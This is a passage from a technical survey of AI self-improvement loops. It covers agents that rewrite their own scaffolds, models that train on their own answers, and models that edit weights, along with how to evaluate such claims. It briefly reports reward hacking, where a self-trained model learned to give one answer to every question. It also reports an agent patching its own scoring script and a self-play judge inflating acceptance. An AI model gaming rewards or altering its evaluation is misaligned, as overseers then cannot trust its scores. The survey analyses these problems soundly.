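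2. **Self-edit.** A fixed procedure examines the parent's results and code and writes an instruction for what to improve. The parent then carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, and more if it does well on those.
4. **Archive.** If the new agent works, it joins the archive and can become a parent, even if it scored lower than its own parent.

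For a successor system with a very similar sampling rule, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give an agent with score α and n working children this weight:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α_mid is the average score of the three best agents, and an agent's chance of being selected is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, an agent with a score equal to α_mid and four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 20 points lower but has no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be selected.

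DGM raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of coding tasks in several languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% in 80 iterations. The loop did not use most of the Polyglot tasks, so the Polyglot gain is better evidence of general improvement than SICA's gain.

### A good score and good descendants

SICA and DGM both rely on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks will also be better at changing its own code. This is plausible because both are programming. Wenyi Wang and colleagues examined the assumption in 2025 while building the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), and found that an agent's own benchmark score is a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be.

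HGM therefore scores an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. It pools the clade's test results and is more likely to expand agents whose clades do well. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its four children average 45%, while agent B scores 40% and its four children average 52%. SICA's rule would rank A above B if cost and time were equal. HGM would rank B higher, because B's clade averages 49.6% and A's averages 46%.

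A high-scoring agent might have poor descendants because its score came from a trick that works only on particular tasks, or because its code has become so tangled that further edits tend to break it. Either way, the finding weakens a common argument that gains will compound because each improvement in coding automatically makes the next one easier to find.

The clade measure has limits too. It can't be applied to a new agent, which has no descendants yet. A clade may also succeed either because the ancestor was good at editing or because its code was a good base for others to edit. Only the first would mean that the improver had got better. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that moves the improver to a new setting without the code it was improving.

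### Making the improver editable

*Hyperagents* includes such an experiment. Its system extends DGM and puts two agents into one program. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own part. People wrote DGM's procedure for choosing what to improve, and it never changed. Here the meta agent decides what to improve and can rewrite how it decides. Its first prompt is just an instruction to "Modify any part of the codebase" at a given location. The meta agent can also see the earlier results and how many iterations remain.

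The model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the rule for sampling parents in the main experiments. On Polyglot, the system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% in 80 iterations, a gain similar to DGM's. Jenny Zhang and colleagues then ran it for 100 iterations on two tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a machine-learning paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the run, the robot had to learn to walk forward. In the final test, agents had to write a new reward function that made it raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, on scales from 0 to 1.

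| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to the two tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, full version | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full version clearly beat the one with an unchanging meta agent, which suggests that rewriting the meta agent helped. The starting score of 0.0 on paper review exaggerates the gain, because the starting agent failed to give its answers in the required format and part of the early progress was just learning to do so. The full version also scored higher than the hand-adapted DGM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

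Zhang and colleagues separated the improver from its code in an experiment on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical-olympiad problems. They took agents from the earlier runs, froze the meta agent so it could no longer improve, and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. They then repeated the experiment, carrying over only one of the two agents and using the original version of the other.

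| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in test score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Neither agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the later improver was better at improving, on a task it had never seen. During the earlier runs, it had written a tracker to record which changes raised the score, and a memory to store conclusions and plans. In one entry, it noted that version 55 predicted paper decisions most accurately but was too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine them. Two versions later, it recorded that a change had over-corrected and made the agent accept 94% of papers.

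This is the strongest evidence that an agent can learn to improve itself, but the comparison was with an improver that began with almost no guidance. The olympiad graders also started at 0.0 because of the answer format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix formats had a large advantage. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep improving themselves for 200 iterations, systems that started with the experienced agents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a significant difference. The experience may have saved time, but there is little sign that it led to better final graders.

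Gains over a strong starting point were also smaller. In 200 iterations, an experienced meta agent raised the accuracy of ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Eight days against two years

Most of these systems worked on ordinary coding tasks. Weco, a company that builds AI research agents, tested a loop on tasks closer to machine-learning engineering: training models, devising algorithms for programming contests, and improving other agents' scaffolds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Weco's system, AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a visible score and tries to raise the score within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another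 agent rewrites the research agent's code.

The research agent finally chooses one solution per task, and the system scores it on hidden data. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores, and the system keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Grading on hidden data mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran well enough to get a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible scores.

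Only the research agent's code could change. The tasks, budgets, selection rule and models stayed fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. The outer agent, which proposed all 99 rewrites in the main run, also stayed fixed. It was the company's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. But the outer agent was no better on the eighth day than on the first, so this run by itself is closer to ordinary tuning, applied to a scaffold instead of a prompt.

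In eight days without human help, AIDE² accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the production agent. The average accepted step was about 0.011, which is not much larger than differences that Srikanth and colleagues treat as noise. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the run:

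| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

ALE-Bench consists of problems from programming contests. MLE-Bench scores the agent by its average percentile in past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. FML-Bench uses the codebases of machine-learning research projects. In WeatherBench 2, the agent's task is to improve the core of a weather-forecasting model.

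The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It also clearly beat the production agent on ALE-Bench, where two years of human work had produced nothing better than the starting agent. Its lead over the production agent is about one standard error on MLE-Bench, and the two are practically tied on FML-Bench. The gap on WeatherBench 2 is large but is based on one task and three runs. The claim that eight days beat two years of human work therefore overstates the result. The claim is weaker still because the production agent also had to fit into a commercial product, and because it wrote every rewrite. The figures also come from the company itself.

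Much of the gain seems to come from spending money better. The starting agent put its full history of attempts into nearly every prompt, so its prompts grew longer as it worked. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made the prompts about 7 times smaller on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench by the end of a run. Smaller prompts cost less, so the agent can make more attempts on a fixed budget. The final agent also alternates among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, while its predecessor always refined the best solution so far. One new rule, however, was meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, and it never changed which solution the agent chose when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs.

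Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether a discovered agent was a better improver than the production agent. In this "ignition test", the discovered agent, from step 47, and the production agent each ran the outer loop three times for 50 steps, starting from the same code. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The discovered agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but three runs are too few to tell whether that difference is real. The researchers call the test inconclusive and say that a decisive version would cost too much. The result does suggest that AIDE² can produce an improver about as good as the one people built.

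### A skill for writing skills

Testing an improver takes far fewer resources if the thing it improves is small. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent can load when they seem useful for a task. The procedure for improving skills is itself a skill, called the meta-skill. An agent follows it to improve other skills and to rewrite the meta-skill itself.

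The score for a meta-skill m resembles STOP's meta-utility, except that it measures gains. For each practice problem q in a set Q, the agent starts with a basic skill s₀ and uses m to produce an improved skill s*. The score is the average gain:

score(m) = (1/|Q|) Σ [S(s*) − S(s₀)]

S is the average reward an agent earns on the problem's tasks when the skill is available. The agent can change any part of the meta-skill, including the steps for reviewing and choosing candidates, but not the model (GPT-6 Luna in the main experiments), the scaffold or the scoring. A separate reviewer checks that each new version keeps the meta-skill's essential functions.

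Tao and colleagues improved the meta-skill once, then used it to write skills for 83 tasks from SkillsBench, which includes software, science and office work, allowing up to four candidates per skill. Agents passed 45.5% of trials with no skill, 55.9% with skills from the original meta-skill, 56.4% with skills written by people and 60.7% with skills from the improved meta-skill. Improving the meta-skill took roughly 96 million input tokens, about as many as optimising eleven ordinary skills.

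The rise from 55.9% to 60.7% comes from a direct comparison of an earlier improver with a later one under the same limit on candidates, which AIDE²'s main run does not include. The gain ranged from 11 to 24 points in software, media and mathematics (28 tasks in all), but the improved meta-skill did slightly worse than the original in cybersecurity, science and industrial systems. Tao and colleagues attribute the gain to a stricter standard of evidence. The original meta-skill sometimes counted a problem as fixed because the new skill mentioned it, while the improved one requires an agent using the skill to make progress on the problem.

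The comparison covers only the beginning and end of the process. It shows that the meta-skill became better at improving ordinary skills, but not whether the improved version would also be better at rewriting itself. STOP also left that question open in 2023.

### Fixed weights and human-written tests

In all these systems, the agent can change only the scaffold Σ, and the model's weights θ stay fixed. This seems to limit the loops in two ways.

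A model has to be good enough to run the loop at all. STOP made GPT-3.5 and Mixtral worse. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports an attempt to run Hyperagents with three much stronger open models, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They produced only empty or broken changes, so the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead. The attempt also uncovered an accidental leak of the answer key in the released code. The leak's effect on the published results is unknown.

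Models that already do well on a task may gain little from a better scaffold. SICA improved little when Robeyns and colleagues ran it on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The agent started with an average of 76%, while o3-mini, one of the models it used, scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks by itself. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and the researchers suspect that some of the reasoning steps it added interrupted the model's own reasoning.

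In Weco's comparison across models on ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the final scaffold, more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in the original one (1796). A better scaffold can evidently make up for a weaker model on some tasks. On MLE-Bench, however, the final scaffold made no clear difference for Fable 5, the strongest model there. If this pattern holds, scaffold improvements will matter less for machine-learning engineering as models get better, unless the loops also find improvements that only strong models can use.

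People also wrote the evaluators, chose the tasks and decided what counted as a good result. They kept the final scores out of the agent's control, partly for safety and partly because a system that can change its own scoring can raise its score without improving. But the agent can still affect how it is evaluated. In AIDE², the scoring script for one task crashed if a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch to prevent this. The patch was sensible, but it changed how the evaluation ran.

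Relying on tests made by people also limits what a loop can learn. Tao and colleagues note that Skill∞ only works where a program can calculate rewards reliably. Hyperagents scored paper reviewing against decisions that conferences had already made, even though experts often disagree about papers. An agent could learn to predict those decisions without learning to recognise a good idea that the reviewers had missed.

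## Can a model supply its own training signal?

A new prompt changes what a model reads, but training changes the model itself. When a model trains on its own answers, each update to the weights is roughly:

θ ← θ + η · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

Here π(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives answer y to question x. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that answer more likely, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The training signal is r, the reward. If r is 1, the answer becomes more likely. If r is 0, nothing changes, and if r is negative, the answer becomes less likely.

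A model can generate as many answers y as the budget allows. Assigning the reward r is harder, because rewarding wrong answers makes them more common, and the next round then starts from a worse model. Ren and colleagues classify loops that update a model's weights by the source of the training signal, which can be examples the model writes, judgments it makes, or experience of something outside it.

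### From an answer key to self-judgment

Eric Zelikman, who later led the work on STOP, introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) with colleagues in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and a program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, the program gives it the right answer, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. The program then trains the original model on all the reasoning it has kept, and the newly trained model writes the reasoning for the next round.

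The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt, 60.0% after training on the answers alone, and 72.5% after STaR. STaR's training rounds continue until the score stops rising. On addition problems, the model reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, but on GSM8K's word problems it ended at only 10.7%.

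In STaR, the model generates its own examples, but the training signal comes from an answer key that people supplied. Checking answers against the key also can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which is common when there are only five answers to choose from.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, January 2024) used no answer key. After initial training on a few thousand examples from people, Llama 2 70B wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. Training then made the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. To measure progress, another model compared its answers to open-ended instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's and chose the better one. Llama won 9.9% of these comparisons before the first round of this training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two, when the experiment ended. Its grades' agreement with human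 rankings also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%.

The answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and model judges tend to rate long answers higher, so length may account for part of the gain. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues suggested that the training mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better.

### Why checking must be easier than producing

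A model can teach itself even though the same weights write and grade its answers, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication.

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. When it grades its own work, it approves a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. Among the answers it approves, the share that are right is:

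p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p is 50%, a is 70% and b is 30%, then p′ is 70%, so training on the approved answers could raise the model's accuracy by up to 20 points. If a equals b, p′ equals p and the model learns nothing, however many answers it grades. If a is smaller than b, training makes the model worse.

Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), call the difference between p′ and p the generation-verification gap (their definition also covers scores that are not simply right or wrong). They found that the gap generally grew with the amount of computation used in a model's original training, which favours large models. They found little or no gap on questions that only require recalling a fact, since a model that doesn't know the fact can't check an answer either. When they repeated the process, the gap shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds. By then the model approved most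 of its own answers, so its approval no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), also identifies feedback quality as a central constraint.

### What a vote can teach

A model can also grade its answers without judging them at all. It answers the same question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. For example, suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one with probability p. The right answer wins a vote among 11 independent attempts with this probability:

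P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 11

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts are right. P is about 75% when p is 60%, and about 25% when p is 40%. If training then made the model answer as the vote does, a second round would raise the 75% to about 97% and lower the 25% to about 3%.

Voting only strengthens the answer the model already gives most often, whether or not it is right. If the model is right 60% of the time on two thirds of its questions and 40% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy starts at 53%. Repeated voting raises the average towards a ceiling of 67%, where the model is always right on the first group and always wrong on the second.

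Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in April 2025, trains a model on test questions without seeing their answers, by rewarding attempts that match the model's own most common answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2%. The final model also beat a majority vote among the original model's answers. One reason is that the votes improve during training. Another is that competition problems have many possible answers, so most rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. If the most common answer is wrong but makes up only a sixth of the attempts, the other five sixths get no reward, which is correct for most of them because they are wrong too. The gains were smaller on harder problems.

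Longer training on votes can make a model worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that self-training at first improved a model about as much as training with true answers. Its score later collapsed because it had learned to give the same final answer to every question. Its answers always matched each other, so it earned the full reward. This is reward hacking, which also threatens a loop's goals.

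Huang, Block and colleagues describe the general process as "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In their account, the model's own probabilities serve as the reward, and training concentrates the model on its most likely answer:

y*(x) = arg max_y π(y | x; θ)

A fully sharpened model gives y* almost every time, so sharpening doesn't help on questions where y* is wrong. Sharpening also works only if the good answer appears often enough among the model's attempts for training to find it.

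Reliability matters a great deal in long tasks, so self-training can be useful even if it is only elicitation, a label people sometimes use to dismiss it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row without an error about 12% of the time, if errors are independent and it can't correct them. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A machine-learning engineer's work has many such steps, so sharpening alone could let a model finish jobs that it almost never finished before.

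### Setting its own problems

A loop that trains on a fixed set of questions eventually runs out of useful ones. In R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues released in August 2025, two copies of one model therefore train each other. The Challenger writes mathematics problems and the Solver answers each one several times. The most common answer becomes the label for training the Solver. The main part of the Challenger's reward is:

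r = 1 − 2 |s − ½|

Here s is the share of the Solver's answers that match the most common one. The reward is highest when the answers are split evenly, which favors problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. The table gives the average score on a set of mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
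| Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.7 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The share of correct labels fell from about 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, because the Challenger looks for questions that split the Solver's vote, and a vote is least reliable on those questions. In longer runs, the scores eventually fell, and they fell sooner for smaller models.

Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025, also has one model set and solve problems, but it checks the answers by running code. Each problem involves a small Python program. The model must predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that matches some examples. The reward for setting a problem is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if all attempts succeed or all fail. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

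Zhao's group trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without any problems written by people, and its average over coding and mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.2 points. The 3B version gained 5.7 points and the 14B version gained 13.2. On problems like those in training, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the other two kept improving. The group trained only on code, yet the 7B model's mathematics average rose by about 15 points.

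### What running code changes

An outside check can find an answer the model seldom gives. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and makes 11 attempts. At least one attempt is right with probability 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%, and good tests will identify it. If there were only two possible answers, a majority vote among the 11 attempts would choose the right one about 0.03% of the time. Training on the solution that passed the tests makes the model more likely to produce it, so the success rate starts above 10% in the next round.

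The method fails if the model never finds a correct solution, because it then has no reward to learn from. It also depends on good tests, because a wrong program can pass weak ones.

Researchers disagree about whether this extends a model's abilities in practice. In 2025, Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training with checked rewards. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when both had hundreds of attempts. By this measure, training had only made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, even though the signal came from outside. *ProRL* (2025), a reply from NVIDIA researchers, reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. If both results hold, the length and variety of training matter as well as the source of the signal.

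### Writing its own study notes

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced in June 2025, gives the model more control over its training. *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which can contain restated facts, conclusions that follow from the passage and, for some tasks, settings such as the size and number of training steps. An inner loop trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests it. An outer loop rewards the self-edits that led to better results, so the model learns to write better ones.

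Without further training, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 32.7% of questions about passages it could no longer see. Training on the passages raised the score to 33.5%, and adding the model's own notes about them raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, which taught the model to write better notes, the score reached 47.0%. Notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%.

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% matters most for self-improvement because it came from the model getting better at writing material that it could learn from itself. But the outer loop needed test questions with known answers.

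El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports a success rate of 72.5% on another task, compared with 20% without the outer loop. The task used visual puzzles selected to be simple enough for a model with 1 billion weights, and the final test included only eight. The article also reports that repeated self-edits made the model worse at what it had learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The method does not protect old knowledge when an update changes the weights that store it.

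### Model collapse and how to avoid it

Training on generated text can also damage a model gradually. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The text got worse with each generation, and by the ninth, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

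A simple statistical example shows why. Suppose that each "model" is a bell curve, and the next one estimates its mean and variance from n numbers drawn from the last. Rare values often fail to appear in the sample, so on average the estimated variance σ² shrinks:

E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ

With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. Each generation loses a few more of the rare cases and passes its errors on to the next.

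This result depends on discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that in linear regression, a simple model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one trains only on its predecessor's output, so after ten generations it is ten times its first value. If the data accumulate, with the original data included, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times (π²/6) its first value. In Shumailov's own experiment, the models also degraded much less when each training set kept a tenth of the original text.

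Selecting the data also helps. Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse if it selects well enough among the generated examples. A self-training loop can therefore avoid collapse by keeping real data and checking what it adds. STaR also restarts from the original model in every round, so damage to the weights doesn't accumulate. The examples can still become less varied because each model generates the next one's training data.

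### Organising copies of the same model

Much of a machine-learning engineer's output, such as a research report, has no answer that a short program can check. In October 2026, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried to get a useful signal for such work by dividing it among copies of one model. They started with Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and ran this cycle twice:

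1. For each task, the model writes a workflow, a text that gives copies of the model different roles and specifies what information they pass on. The copies do the task, and the model compares the result with the best one so far and revises the workflow.
2. The copies then do each task 18 times with the best workflow. The model compares the results in pairs, and a program keeps up to 15 of the best runs for training.
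3. The program removes the workflow from the prompts and trains the model on those runs, so that it learns to organise the work without the instructions.
4. The trained model takes over every role for the next cycle.

The first cycle trained the model on 119 runs from eight research tasks. Two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged the results on three other tasks, and the loop never used their judgments. After one cycle, the trained model beat the base model in 53.9% of the judgments, not much better than the 50% expected if nothing had changed. After two cycles, it beat the base model in 69.9% and the first-cycle model in 60.8%. So the second cycle improved the model more than the first, unlike in R-Zero, but two cycles and three test tasks are too few to show a trend.

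The results on public benchmarks were mixed. Scores rose from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, and from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. The score on DSBench, a data-science test, barely changed (0.473 to 0.482, with a spread of about 0.02 to 0.03 between runs). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.3% and then 35.2%.

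Most interestingly, the model seems to have become better at making improvements. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, even though Lee and colleagues had trained it only on doing tasks. They also gave the unchanged base model workflows written by itself and by the first-cycle model. It did better with the first-cycle model's workflows in 64% of comparisons. This test separates the quality of a workflow from the skill of the model carrying it out, but its 12 tasks included the training tasks, so part of the advantage may not carry over to new work.

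Lee and colleagues found that replacing the evaluator with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the evaluator and the part that proposes workflows. They concluded that the ability to propose good changes can limit the speed of such a loop more than the ability to judge them. This is consistent with the need for a verification gap, since the base model could already judge these tasks fairly well.

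### Changing weights without training

All these loops use a training procedure to turn a signal into new weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described an experiment in which a language model chose the new weights itself. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra could run code, examine the small model's answers to practice problems and test its changes, but it could not use ordinary training.

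Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in two of the small model's layers and changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total, to weaken that pattern. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the results in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

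The small model could evidently solve many of these problems all along. When the researchers tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. According to the Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), Gemma's ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that an edit could remove.

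This was not self-improvement either, because Astra's own weights never changed and the model it edited was thousands of times smaller. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, told Hindustan Times that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*).

Two weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), mostly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model could edit its own weights. The Rio Times, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), dated the preprint to 16 November and had found no independent replication ten days after that.

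The model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights, gets its own weights, graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python workspace that blocks training. It can run itself up to 20 times, either to test an edit or to read its hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. One kind of edit changes a matrix of weights W like this:

W ← W − α u uᵀ W

Here u is a direction in the hidden states, such as the average difference between answers that finish and answers that run out of tokens. The edit reduces what W contributes in that direction by the fraction α. In the main experiment, a program then checks the edit on practice problems the model has not seen, and the model decides whether to submit it.

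Fan and colleagues ran eight such sessions. They tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The unedited model scored 57.2%.

| Session | Decision | Gain in the check (points) | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Submitted | 6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Withdrew, no edit kept | – | – |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew after the check | 0.2 each | – |
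| 8 | Submitted | 2.5 | 63.8% |

The gain in session 1 could easily be chance, but those in sessions 2 and 8 are too large for that. The best edit just added 0.5 to one kind of setting in all 48 layers of a certain type, which according to the model makes those layers forget earlier text faster. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is about as much as accuracy rose. As in the MIT experiment, the edit mostly seems to have removed an obstacle to using abilities the model already had.

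Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-edit emerges with scale, because three smaller versions of the model failed. The version with 2 billion weights changed nothing, while those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights and could no longer solve problems. This is weak evidence because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, with answers limited to 16,384 tokens, and the 27-billion version also withdrew its edit under that limit. The larger model succeeded only in sessions with a shorter limit, which left time for more tests, and the smaller models were never given such sessions.

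In another experiment, the researchers overwrote part of one layer in a copy of the model with strong noise, and the copy could no longer solve anything. The undamaged model examined the copy and found the faulty matrix, which contained a weight 1,397 times the matrix's median. It limited the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 healthy ones. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. Changing only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. The model found the fault without any hint about where it was, but naturally occurring weaknesses are unlikely to stand out so clearly.

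Gains from separate sessions do not add up, although the abstract's phrase "each edit improving on the last" suggests that they do. According to the appendix, every session starts from the original weights, and a newly submitted edit replaces the previous one. The 63.8% is therefore the result of one edit to the original model, not of eight rounds of improvement.

Even the steady rise from 57.8% to 61.3% to 63.8% depends on the order of the sessions. The check compares each new edit only with the original model, and session 2's edit scored well above session 8's. If session 8 had come first, session 2's edit would have replaced it, and accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. Testing whether gains can accumulate across sessions would require starting a session from the edited weights, which Fan and colleagues leave for future work.

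## How could one tell self-improvement from ordinary prompt tuning?

If a loop raises an agent's score from 40% to 70% over five rounds, the loop may have become better at making improvements. The rise could also come from luck, extra attempts, changes that suit only one benchmark, or a few useful edits found by an improver that did not itself get better. Five tests can separate these explanations.

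In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) counted how often researchers ran such tests in 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. The paper distinguishes claims about the final system (the product) from claims about the process that made it, and a high final score is evidence only for claims about the product.

### Lasting changes and new tasks

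A change counts as self-improvement only if it lasts after the task ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Phil Schmid's website, warns that retrying a failed task is easy to mistake for learning. To test whether a change persists, researchers can end the session, clear the temporary state, and give the agent later tasks with and without the saved change. If the saved change makes no difference, the agent had only adapted to the original task. Extra thinking time fails this test because the next task starts with the same model and scaffold.

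A lasting change may still have scored well by luck, so the next test uses held-out tasks. Suppose 20 versions of an agent are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average by chance, but that same version will average 50% on 50 new tasks. A loop that keeps the top version and reports its first score would therefore show a gain of about 13 points even though the agent had not improved.

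The grader has to be independent too. Chen and colleagues cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, while the share that matched hidden correct answers stayed the same. New tasks would not have exposed this if the same judge had graded them.

Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to choose changes. Only 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and tested the results, so most of the others' results could reflect one lucky run. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the figures for such studies were lower, at 45% and 14%.

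### More attempts at the same price

A loop that tests many versions of an agent also makes many attempts at each task. The unchanged agent might do just as well if it had the same number of attempts and kept the best one. To rule this out, researchers compare the loop with repeated sampling from the unchanged agent, using the same amount of compute for both.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Their loop was AHE (Agentic Harness Engineering), in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the scaffold after reading records of earlier attempts. Each method had five attempts per task.

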